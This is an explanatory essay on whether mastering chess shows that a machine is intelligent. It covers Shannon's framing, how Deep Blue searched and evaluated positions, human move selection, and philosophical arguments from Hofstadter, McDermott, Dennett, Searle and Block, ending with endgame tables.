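# Whether mastering a bounded domain such as chess shows that a machine is intelligent

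## Chess as a test of machine intelligence, and where motivation comes in

Computer chess, the branch of computing that deals with programs that play chess, has served since about 1950 as a test case in arguments about whether machines can think. Two questions recur in those arguments. The first is whether a machine that plays chess superbly is thereby intelligent, in general or at least at chess. The second concerns motivation. People become good at chess because they want to, and that desire leads them to spend years learning. Can a programmer write something that serves the same function directly into a machine, or does it have to develop in some other way?

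People associated chess with the mind long before computers existed. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton that was secretly operated by a human player hidden inside. It drew audiences for 84 years and beat Napoleon. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how people widely took chess ability as a strong sign of general intelligence, so a machine that could play chess seemed to bear on what makes humans distinctive. The first genuine chess machine, Leonardo Torres y Quevedo's device of 1914, could play only a king and rook against a lone king, an ending simple enough for explicit rules to cover.

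### A bounded domain

Chess is a *bounded domain*, a task whose permitted actions, relevant facts and measure of success are fixed in advance. The rules list the moves, and checkmate wins. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) needed only five items to describe a position, leaving aside one rule about repetition: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last pawn move or capture. He coded the board as 64 whole numbers, one per square, each between −6 and +6. Nothing outside those five items affects which moves are legal or whether a position is won or lost.

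Bounded does not mean small. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10<sup>43</sup>, far too many for any machine to store.

Running a household differs on all three counts. Nobody could write out the permitted actions. The relevant facts might include a smell of gas, a guest's allergy or a teenager's bad mood, and they change by the hour. Two people in the same family may disagree about whether the day went well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) lists domestic robots among the systems that need flexibility for similar reasons. Chollet argues that performance on one task is a good measure if doing that task as specified is all anyone wants from the system, but a poor one if the system must cope with situations its creator did not plan for.

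*Skill* means how well a system performs one task, regardless of how it acquired that ability.

### Shannon's dilemma

Shannon did not expect a chess program to be useful in itself. He wanted a "wedge" for attacking other problems, and his list of those ran from routing telephone calls to translating languages and orchestrating a melody. He gave four reasons for starting with chess:

- Its rules define both the moves and the goal sharply.
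- It is neither trivial nor too difficult for a satisfactory solution.
- People generally hold that playing it well takes thinking.
- Its discrete structure suits a digital computer.

*A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), the popular version Shannon wrote for *Scientific American*, adds that chess has a practical advantage, since the result of a game against a person gives a clear measure of the machine's ability.

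Most of these are engineering reasons, but Shannon drew a dilemma from the remark about thinking. If someone builds a machine that plays chess skilfully, people must either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or "further restrict" their concept of thinking so that chess no longer counts as proof of it.

Ensmenger places Shannon among those who saw chess mastery as an indicator of general intelligence, which seemed to imply that a chess-playing computer would be intelligent too. Shannon's own position was more careful. He let readers either accept that the machine thinks or deny it and stop treating good chess alone as evidence of thought.

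In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were working on their own chess program, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the line to a later article by Simon.) This is a claim about engineering as well as minds, because it assumes that nobody could get a machine to play well without first finding out how people think and building that in.

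The bet failed, as Simon more or less conceded. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported his reaction in February 1996, just after IBM's computer Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon said he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would allow machines to match people. Ensmenger is more critical of the research programme as a whole. He argues that the techniques that won computer chess tournaments drew researchers away from more general ones and produced little fundamental theory, so computers got much better at chess while fewer people cared.

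### The inference and its gap

Behind all this lies an inference that people often make without spelling it out:

1. People need thought to play chess well.
2. This machine plays chess well.
3. So this machine thinks.

The conclusion does not follow, because the opening premise is about people and the machine is not a person. The argument needs the much stronger premise that *anything* that plays chess well must think. Shannon's statement that skilful play is generally thought to require thinking blurs the difference between these premises because it leaves out who is playing. Two famous definitions of artificial intelligence have the same problem. John McCarthy spoke of making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky of tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*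 points out that both definitions leave open whether actions that indicate intelligence in humans also indicate it in machines.

Shannon's paper contains an apparent counterexample to the stronger premise, though he did not offer it as one. He imagined a "dictionary" listing every possible position together with the correct move. A machine using it would just look up each position and play the listed move. It would play perfect chess, but few people would say that it had thought about anything. There are too many positions for anyone to build such a dictionary, but the example only needs to be conceivable to show that we cannot tell from good moves alone what produced them.

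Inferring intelligence from chess skill feels natural, according to Chollet, because the inference works for humans. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through general abilities they could have used to learn many other things. Their skill is good evidence of those abilities. A program's skill doesn't provide the same evidence, because engineers may have worked out how to win at chess and written the method into the program. In that case, Chollet argues, the intelligence belongs to the engineers.

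The IQ tests that researchers now give to AI systems have much the same problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that the theory behind those tests rests mainly on research with humans. In people, a high score correlates with other abilities, but it is hard to know whether it does in a machine, especially if developers have trained the system on the subtests one at a time.

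Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, observed that every time somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. On this view, Shannon's second option, restricting the concept of thinking, is a dodge that people will go on using forever. The complaint is fair against critics who change their standard only after a machine has met it and who can name no performance that would satisfy them. It is weaker against Chollet, who can say why chess skill was evidence of intelligence in humans and why that reason doesn't apply to a program. A drawback of his answer is that it makes the history of a skill matter, so two players could make identical moves all their lives and the moves would be evidence of intelligence in only one of them.

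### Three conclusions

One might draw any of three conclusions about a machine that masters chess. The *general claim* is that mastering a bounded domain shows intelligence that extends beyond it. The *limited-scope claim* is that the machine is intelligent within that domain and perhaps nowhere else. The third is that the mastery shows no intelligence at all.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He expected that programs that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, one of them might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged that Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved this prediction, since it could already beat almost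 anyone but had no way of answering "What is checkmate?", let alone discussing poetry. Mastering chess therefore doesn't prove that a program has general intelligence, because a program can do it without any.

A machine that has mastered only chess may still have some intelligence. Simon said in 1996 that there are different types of thinking and that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar view of isolated abilities in general, comparing them to those of human savants and describing them as genuine but piecemeal intelligence.

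The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He told the same reporter that chess is mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has an optimal move. To him, a machine that beats people at chess matters no more than a pocket calculator that beats them at sums. Hofstadter had by then taken Shannon's second option. "I used to think chess required thought," he said, but he now realized it didn't; one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings. The comparison is good, but it can also support the opposite view. Aeroplanes do fly, so a defender of the limited-scope claim could reply that thinking corresponds to flying, and flapping only to the human way of thinking.

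### Where motivation comes in

Hofstadter imagined a program that gets bored. Searle, explaining what Deep Blue lacked, asked whether it worried about its next move. When they tried to describe a real mind playing chess, both men chose states that have nothing to do with the quality of the moves.

Part of what they were trying to describe is *motivation*, which here means whatever sets a system's goals, ranks them, and directs its attention and learning, with or without feeling. In people, motivation usually comes with feeling, and the effects on chess are easy to see. Strong players study for thousands of hours, and the more competitive ones tend to study more.

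Motivation also affects how players spend their hours. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that they spent more than 90% of their time playing games. Deliberate practice, the kind people do to improve, was 3.61 times as efficient for learning. The study recorded what players did but not why, so it is more direct evidence about how practice leads to skill than about how motivation leads to practice. *Deliberate practice*, a review of research on chess expertise, found strong evidence that abundant practice of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for high-level performance, so the motivation to practice is not enough by itself.

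One could still argue that motivation explains only why somebody acquired a skill, not what the skill consists in. Perhaps, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, computers are just dispassionate thinkers. That reply seems reasonable for feelings but less convincing for motivation in the wider sense, because even a dispassionate learner needs something to determine what it should learn next. In a household, for example, somebody has to decide whether a smell of gas is more urgent than the laundry. In a bounded domain such as chess, the task supplies most of that direction, because there is one goal and the rules state it, so a machine can master chess with hardly any motivation.

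Shannon's chess machine had hardly any motivation. He counted freedom from laziness and nerves among its advantages over a human player, since it would never blunder out of overconfidence or defeatism. The human mind's advantages were flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn. He wrote that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Only a better program could improve its play, and the desire for one had to come from the designer. Shannon joked that a designer who kept losing to the machine could, if "sufficiently nettled", reprogram it to look fewer moves ahead.

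### What the designer writes

The most direct way for a designer to try to put motivation into the machine as well is *top-down simulation*, reproducing a mental capacity by writing its goals, rules and structure directly into a program. The alternatives are easiest to tell apart by what the designer writes.

The designer may write a program's goals, as Shannon did. His program would score positions with a formula that counted a queen as 9 and a rook as 5, and subtracted half a point for a doubled pawn. He set the king at 200 so that it would outweigh everything else combined. Shannon chose these numbers to represent a player's sense of what is worth having on a chessboard. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1963 that human goals never come singly and ready-made like this.

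The designer may instead write only a *reward*, a score for how well a learning system is doing, and leave the system to find out which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Shannon suggested that a higher-level program might vary the numbers in the formula and keep whichever values won the most games, though he thought the methods available in 1950 were not very practical. The designer would still decide that winning is good, but would no longer decide that a rook is worth five pawns. Others in that decade saw the same choice. In 1958 Friedberg, a researcher quoted by Chollet, wrote that for tasks such as translating or practising a profession, people must either reduce the activity to a science so exact that they can tell a machine precisely how to do it, or develop a machine that can do it without such precise instructions.

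The remaining option is for the designer to write a process that produces rewards instead of writing the rewards directly. A system might reward itself whenever it learned something new, or its rewards might come from simulated evolution or the needs of a body. Hofstadter's bored program would presumably require something like this, since a score for wins and losses at chess would never lead it to prefer poetry. Somebody still has to write the process, though, so it is debatable whether the resulting motives are the machine's own or still the designer's, produced indirectly.

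## How a chess program wins by searching

The chess programs that caught up with human champions in the twentieth century chose each move by *search*, a method Shannon had outlined in 1950. A program searches by working through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. It is hard to say whether that counts as thinking without knowing the few steps involved.

### The game tree and minimax

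The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a branch from there, and so on until the game ends. Programmers call one move by one player a *ply*, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

A computer that could follow every line of play to its end would need no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It could work backwards from the finished games and label every earlier position as won, drawn or lost. Shannon imagined that two players with unlimited intellects would look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree a draw. Real computers can't search every line. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each player in a game, there are about 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play, and a machine that checked one every microsecond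 would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

The program stops searching after a certain number of plies and uses an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores a position, to estimate who is ahead. A high score favors White and a low one favors Black. Besides counting pieces, Shannon's formula gave each side a tenth of a point for each of its legal moves, because the player with more freedom of movement usually has the better game.

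*Minimax* is the procedure that turns these estimates into a move. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The program evaluates the positions that result, except for two that it hasn't looked at yet:

| White's move | Values after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, unknown, unknown | at most 2 |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

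After A, Black would choose the reply worth 3, since the others are better for White. After C, Black would choose the reply worth 2 and avoid the one worth 14. B is worth at most 2 whatever the unknown values are, because Black has a reply worth 2 and would choose another only if it were worth less. White should therefore play A, which is worth 3.

A deeper search repeats the same two operations. The evaluation function gives the value of each position where the search stops. Each earlier position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. The program works back up the tree in this way until it reaches the root.

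The search is least reliable where it stops. If it stops when White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the evaluation will show White a whole queen ahead. Programs therefore keep searching past the limit until the captures are over. They can still miss a disaster just beyond the last position examined, a problem programmers call the *horizon effect*. Ensmenger gives the example of a position that White can win in ten moves, although a search of fewer than 20 plies will not find the win.

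### Alpha-beta pruning

In the example, White could reject B after seeing one reply. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies that shortcut throughout the tree. The program keeps two numbers as it searches: alpha, the best result White can already guarantee, and beta, the best result Black can guarantee in the current line. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, the program can abandon the line, because one of the players would avoid it.

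With the numbers above, it works like this:

1. The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. Alpha is now 3.
2. It looks at the first reply to B, which is worth 2, so beta for that branch is 2. Since 3 is greater than 2, it drops B and never evaluates the other two replies.
3. It looks at the replies to C. The values 14 and 5 are both above 3, so it has to keep going until it reaches the 2.

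That takes seven evaluations instead of nine. If the reply worth 2 had come first under C as well, the program would have needed only five.

Koenig (2019) explains in *Adversarial Search* that alpha-beta always chooses the same move as plain minimax but can often search twice as deep in the same time. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With 30 moves in every position, a four-ply search has 810,000 end positions. If the program always tried the best move first, it would evaluate only 1,799 of them. Nobody knows the best move in advance, so chess programs use rough guesses, such as trying captures first.

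Alpha-beta skips moves only when the scores it has already computed guarantee that they can't affect the choice. A person who dismisses a move at a glance because it looks bad, by contrast, may be wrong.

### Deep Blue

In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu described the machine they had built at IBM to beat Garry Kasparov. The 1997 version had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. One processor searched the top of the tree and passed positions to the others, which searched a few plies (moves by one player) further and handed the last four or five plies to the chips. In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second, with a peak of 330 million. In three minutes it could typically search every line to a depth of about 12 plies.

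Deep Blue searched some lines much further than others. Its designers had seen an earlier machine of theirs lose a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than it had, so they wanted Deep Blue to follow forcing sequences a long way. A move earned "credit" if, for example, it was the only legal move or was much better than every alternative. When a line had enough credit, the program extended it. Some lines may have reached 40 plies. The program also searched to a minimum depth to guard against simple mistakes.

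Deep Blue's evaluation function recognized about 8,000 patterns and gave each a value. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others were subtle. For instance, a rook is usually worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, but Deep Blue also gave it about half that bonus if the pawn in front of it might soon capture something and leave the file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. People had created or tuned most of the patterns by hand, but an automated tool adjusted some of the values and revealed that the designers had systematically undervalued the pawns sheltering a king.

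Deep Blue also drew on human chess in the opening. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. When a position was not in the book, the program could consult a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, which gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently or with good results. For the endgame, Deep Blue had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces.

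Kasparov won the first match, in February 1996, by 4–2, after being tied 2–2 through four games. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Between the matches, Deep Blue's team increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 but spent the vast majority of its time on the evaluation function, because it had decided that the search was already good enough. Since both changed, we can't tell from the results which mattered more. A one-point margin over six games is also weak evidence about which player was stronger.

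"Brute force" describes only part of how Deep Blue worked. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an older type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. By the time the team presented its design at Hot Chips, a conference on processors, its slides listed chip speed as secondary and called for every evaluation term found in chess books. Deep Blue did its own calculating, but much of the knowledge it used to evaluate the position at the end of each line came from people who had studied chess.

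### How people choose a move

Human players search too, but they examine very few positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Shannon described one of these experiments, in which a master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in total. *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964) reports no evidence that anyone considered more than a hundred positions in an analysis lasting up to about 15 minutes. Players may forget to mention some positions, but Newell and Simon thought the true number could not be more than double the estimate. At its average speed, Deep Blue examined nearly 23 billion positions in three minutes.

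People also search in a different order from a program. They keep returning to the same move, checking it more carefully and following it further each time, which de Groot called progressive deepening. They stop to restate the problem, for example by deciding that White must find a way to exploit a particular weakness. When they judge a position, they often mention a single advantage, whereas a program adds up dozens of advantages and disadvantages.

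De Groot could not distinguish strong players from weaker ones by how many positions they examined, though even his weakest players were good enough for local tournaments. He could tell them apart with a memory test, in which they saw a position for three to seven seconds and then had to set it up again. A grandmaster could do it perfectly, and the weaker the player, the worse the result. De Groot concluded that much of a master's skill lies in perception. Shannon similarly wrote that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that recognizing one directs the player's calculations to the lines most likely to work.

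Players thinking aloud can report only what they can put into words, and recognizing a familiar pattern may take a great deal of unconscious processing. The comparison between 44 positions and 23 billion therefore covers only deliberate search.

### Why broad search won

Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to program something closer to the human method. Their 1958 chess program was one of a family that used rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, to decide which moves deserved attention. Such a program might generate only moves that defended an attacked piece or occupied a weak square, then search a limited number of them. A later program that searched for forced checkmates found one eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. Its main heuristic was to look first at moves that left the opponent the fewest replies.

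Finding a forced mate is a special case because the opponent has so few options. In an ordinary position, it is much harder to write a rule that discards bad moves and keeps all the good ones. Shannon warned about this in 1950. A move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it looks like a blunder, but it may be the strongest move on the board. If the rule discards that move, the program can't find it by searching the remaining ones more deeply.

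Shannon still expected selective programs to do better. He calculated that looking at every line three moves deep for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at the very optimistic rate of one per microsecond. Even then, he expected the program to play weakly. He was writing before alpha-beta pruning, which reduces the number of positions a broad search has to evaluate without the risk of discarding a good move. Computers also became much faster. At Deep Blue's average speed, Shannon's billion evaluations would take about eight seconds, even without pruning.

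In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin, dissatisfied with their overcomplicated selective program, went back to searching every move, according to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*. The new version, Chess 4.0, won that year's computer championship, and other programmers began to switch to this broad search. Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* notes that most programs today are still closer to broad search, with some selectivity added.

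Ensmenger argues that researchers favored broad search partly because of chess tournaments. Broad search was easy to write and hard to break, and a version of chess for early home computers fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Search programs also played better on faster computers without new ideas. Tournaments and ratings made this progress visible, which was valuable to a field that had made large promises and had few successes. Researchers had little reason to persist with a more human-like program that might teach them more but would probably lose.

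In Ensmenger's view, this choice determined what AI researchers could learn from chess. In 1958 Newell and Simon had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, so that its workings would reveal something about human thought, but tournaments reward only good moves. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that they would mainly have had "very fast fruit flies," along with some science.

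I think this is right about human psychology, which Deep Blue did little to explain.

Work on chess programs seems to have taught researchers something general. Newell and Simon pointed out that programs for proving theorems used much the same method, searching a tree under the control of heuristics. The success of broad search was also a discovery, since in 1950 even Shannon had expected programs that searched broadly to play badly.

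### Hofstadter's bypass argument

That discovery changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had treated chess as a creative pursuit with no upper limit, like composing music. He had given up that view by 1996, when he made his remark about flying without flapping wings.

The argument behind his remark runs roughly as follows:

1. Success at a task is evidence of thinking only if success would be unlikely without thinking.
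2. A machine can win at chess by a route that bypasses thinking, namely fast search.
3. So when a machine wins at chess, the win alone is no evidence that it thinks.

Hofstadter could still call Kasparov a deep thinker because no human can examine billions of positions in three minutes. A person who plays brilliant chess can't be relying on that kind of search and must be doing something else.

Good chess moves can easily mislead people about a machine's intelligence. In a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review, Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, said that tactics seemed to turn into strategy as Deep Blue searched deeper, and that you could "smell" the beginnings of intelligence. According to a widely repeated account, a bug made Deep Blue play a random legal move in the first game of the 1997 match, and Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence.

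The premise that search bypasses thinking is the most open to attack, and Simon rejected it. He held that human thought consists of recognition plus selective search, and that Deep Blue had both in different proportions. As evidence, he said the program could recognize and discard useless possibilities. That description is generous to alpha-beta, which discards a move only after calculating that it can't matter. Better support for Simon's view is that Deep Blue singled out forcing lines and searched them more deeply, which resembles what strong players do.

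Hofstadter's argument therefore shows only that the score of the match can't settle whether Deep Blue was thinking. Settling that requires looking at how the machine chose its moves, and researchers were divided about that too. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), a collection of workshop papers, includes one titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?"

### The AI effect

The usual reply to Hofstadter is McCorduck's complaint that people stop counting an ability as thinking once a machine has it, a pattern known as the *AI effect*. Hofstadter knew about it, since *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains its most famous formulation, which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

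In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form without getting audited. Computers did not pass the Go test until 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

But people can have a good reason to change their standard for intelligence. Those who believed that strong chess required thought were predicting what a machine would need, and the prediction could turn out to be false. Someone who gives up a test after learning that it doesn't measure what they thought it did is correcting a mistake, just as a teacher would be in dropping an exam that students could pass by memorizing the answer key.

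The change is a correction if the critic can point to something they have learned about the task besides the fact that a machine can now do it. One way to check is to ask the critic to judge the method before telling them the result. Many people in 1950 would have said that a machine comparing millions of numbers a second was not thinking, however well it played. If they said the same in 1997, they had not changed their standard. Someone who would have been impressed by the method until it won has a weaker case for calling their change a correction.

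Treating every method as a way around thinking as soon as somebody understands it is evasion. By that rule, human thought would no longer count as thought once neuroscientists had explained it. A critic has to say what the machine's method lacks, and calling it "only a mechanism" doesn't identify anything missing.

Hofstadter mostly passes these tests. He had made a prediction, it failed, and he could say what he had learned. His new standard is harder to assess. He told the reporter that music and literature, unlike chess, had deep emotional qualities, and the article summarized his view as a claim that they require a soul. If a soul is whatever computers lack, no composition by a computer could ever count. But Hofstadter also said he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level, which suggests he thought it could happen and would matter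 if it did.

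## Whether a narrow expert counts as intelligent within its domain

Hofstadter's bypass argument is only that a win doesn't show whether the winner was thinking, so someone who accepts it can still believe that Deep Blue was intelligent at chess. Philosophers have objected even to this limited claim on several grounds.

### "A little bit" intelligent

Within days of Deep Blue's 1997 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that the machine was "not actually intelligent", because it was so narrow. It could win a game but couldn't recognize a chess piece, pick one up or chat about the game afterwards. Yet he ended by calling it a "little bit" intelligent, since it knew a tremendous amount about a tiny area. These verdicts are compatible if intelligence comes in degrees and depends largely on breadth, because a machine could then have some intelligence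 but too little to be called intelligent.

McDermott was arguing with commentators who saw no intelligence in Deep Blue because it searched millions of moves "blindly". He replied that any worthwhile explanation of intelligence must end in parts that are not themselves intelligent, as a single neuron is not. The individual steps of any truly intelligent computer, he argued, would look as blind as Deep Blue's.

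He also distrusted people's impressions of their own thinking. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied over the years. Because the right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, everyone calls it insight. A computer that does the same thing seems to lack insight because we can watch it go through all 10,000.

This answers one bad objection, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue was intelligent, since washing machines also have unintelligent parts. To show that it was, McDermott argues that a process which gets essentially the same results as an intelligent one is also intelligent, and that Deep Blue's reasoning was recognizably about chess. A chess master could read a log of its calculations, which McDermott says is why IBM wouldn't give Kasparov the logs during the match. He compares handing them over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov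 discussed strategy with his assistants.

McDermott ended with Hofstadter's comparison to flight but drew the opposite conclusion, that Deep Blue really does think about chess, just as a plane really does fly. Everyone agrees on what counts as flying, but nobody has a comparable test for thinking, so the comparison illustrates McDermott's position without giving those who disagree a reason to accept it.

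Larry Hauser, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on AI, argues that isolated abilities can count as thinking. He separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a machine thinks at all, and whether its thinking approaches the human level. He also distinguishes thinking well from thinking about many things. A machine could therefore fall far short of a person and still do some real thinking, as Hauser believes human savants do within their specialities.

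The savant is an imperfect comparison for Deep Blue, because someone who can name the weekday of any date in history also knows what a calendar is and why people care about birthdays, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Hauser's other comparison, with simple animals, fits better. Even so, anyone who counts isolated abilities as intelligence has to say which ones don't qualify. Hauser repeats Searle's joke that, on a generous enough view, water "ingeniously" seeks the easiest way down a hill.

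The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to draw that line. He often explained it with a chess computer. An opponent at the board can't predict the computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits or a listing of its program, but can assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces are, and then work out what it ought to play. For Dennett, a system whose behavior people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them. Water doesn't qualify, because gravity already explains its behavior.

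Dennett also liked a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to anyone about to play the program, although no line of its code contained that thought.

The method only partly works on Deep Blue. Kasparov could be sure it would recapture a queen, but he couldn't foresee its best moves, or he would have beaten it. A more serious problem is that the method may also work on things hardly anyone would call intelligent, and the clearest examples come from chess.

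### The chess room

John Searle thought that Deep Blue did not understand its moves as chess. He used the machine as his main example in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that Kasparov was looking at a board, planning and probably thinking about what defeat would mean, while the computer was handling symbols that could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In his view, the symbols represented bishops and pawns only because the programmers used them that way.

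To support this, Searle adapted his best-known thought experiment, the *Chinese room*, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The chess version goes like this:

1. A man who has never learned chess sits in a locked room. People pass in symbols that, unknown to him, describe positions on a chessboard.
2. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes out more symbols, which describe moves. The book is good enough that he wins.
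3. People outside conclude that he understands chess. They are wrong.
4. The man has done everything that a computer does when it runs a chess program. If running the program doesn't give him an understanding of chess, it doesn't give a computer one either.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle was wrong to focus on the man, who is only the processor. He argued that any understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the many notes the man would have to make. He pointed out that he himself understands English, though none of his neurons do.

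In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) made a similar point about the original Chinese version. He guessed that a clerk working by hand would need 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. In his view, the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on all that paper, and the clerk's ignorance would be irrelevant. Deep Blue's chess would take about as long, since a clerk who evaluated one position a minute, day and night, would need more than 40,000 years to cover the positions the machine examined in three minutes.

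Searle answered that size makes no difference. He argued that the man does not understand because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and neither can the whole system. This is weak as an inference from the part to the whole, for the reason Kurzweil gave about neurons, but stronger as a challenge to say what connects the symbols to the things they stand for.

Chess is an unusually hard case for Searle. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside language, and rules for manipulating the word can't supply the thing it refers to. But a bishop is anything that moves as bishops move, so people can play with bottle caps, or by post with no shared board. If a machine's symbols change exactly as the rules of chess require, there is a good case that they represent chess and couldn't equally represent baseball, which has different rules.

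Searle could grant that and still say that Deep Blue had no idea what a game was, which seems right. The machine had no representation of an opponent with a reputation to lose, or of the point of playing. The philosopher John Haugeland thought the central issue was that computers don't care about anything. The chess room argument is therefore fairly persuasive that Deep Blue didn't understand what chess means in a human life, but much less persuasive that its calculations weren't about chess.

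Some of the replies to Searle are also weaker when applied to chess. Kurzweil argued that a competent questioner would soon expose anyone who didn't really understand a language. A chess opponent can't question the machine this way, because they can only make moves. Moravec thought that machines could have an inner life once they were able to attribute beliefs and feelings to themselves. Deep Blue attributed no beliefs or feelings to itself, so it would fail Moravec's standard as well as Searle's.

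Searle distinguished two senses of "intelligent": a psychological sense, which applies only to things with a mental life, and a sense that depends on the user's purposes. In the second sense, he found it "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess computer was more intelligent at chess than Kasparov, since it got better results. The machine is then intelligent within its domain, but this means only that it is good at chess.

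### Perfect answers without any reasoning

One can doubt that a machine is intelligent without appealing to consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

Block's example is a conversational version of Shannon's imaginary chess dictionary. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large team lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, and a machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. It continues this way until the hour is up. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes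 that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them.

Block uses a chess story to answer the possible objection that he has just invented a new meaning for "intelligent". Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first, and so on. Since a loss on one board is a win on the other, Jones is certain to score one point out of two. Anyone watching would think him brilliant until they learned his method. They would then change their minds about him without feeling that they had changed the meaning of a word.

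Block thought it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent just because they processed information quite differently from us. He also thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, not just its makers'. His argument requires only that one kind of process clearly doesn't count as intelligent.

Deep Blue's prepared openings were echoes, in Block's sense, of the grandmasters who chose them, but most of its other moves were not, because nobody had thought of them before the machine found them. By this standard it did better than Jones, though Block also required "richness" of processing and admitted he couldn't say exactly what that meant.

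Block's machine could never exist in our part of the universe, because it would have to store far more possible conversations (10<sup>1500</sup>, by an estimate he discusses) than there are particles to store them. He needed only a conceivable exception, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. But small versions of his machine do exist for chess. They are called *endgame tables*, and they list the correct move for every position with certain pieces left on the board.

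A computer builds such a table backwards. It lists all the legal positions and marks the checkmates. Then it marks the positions from which a player can force one of those checkmates in one move, then those from which the opponent cannot avoid the positions just marked, and so on until there are none left to mark. It can then play perfectly by looking up each position in the table.

van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe these tables as Chinese rooms that actually work. In 1977 M. R. B. Clarke reported one for king and pawn against king, with 98,304 entries. Around the same time, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one with about four million entries for king and queen against king and rook.

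The side with the queen can nearly always win that ending, and masters could ordinarily do it against any human. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win it against Thompson's table and failed repeatedly. They wanted to know what ideas lay behind the defence, but the table contained only an entry for each position, with no general ideas such as keeping the king away from the edge.

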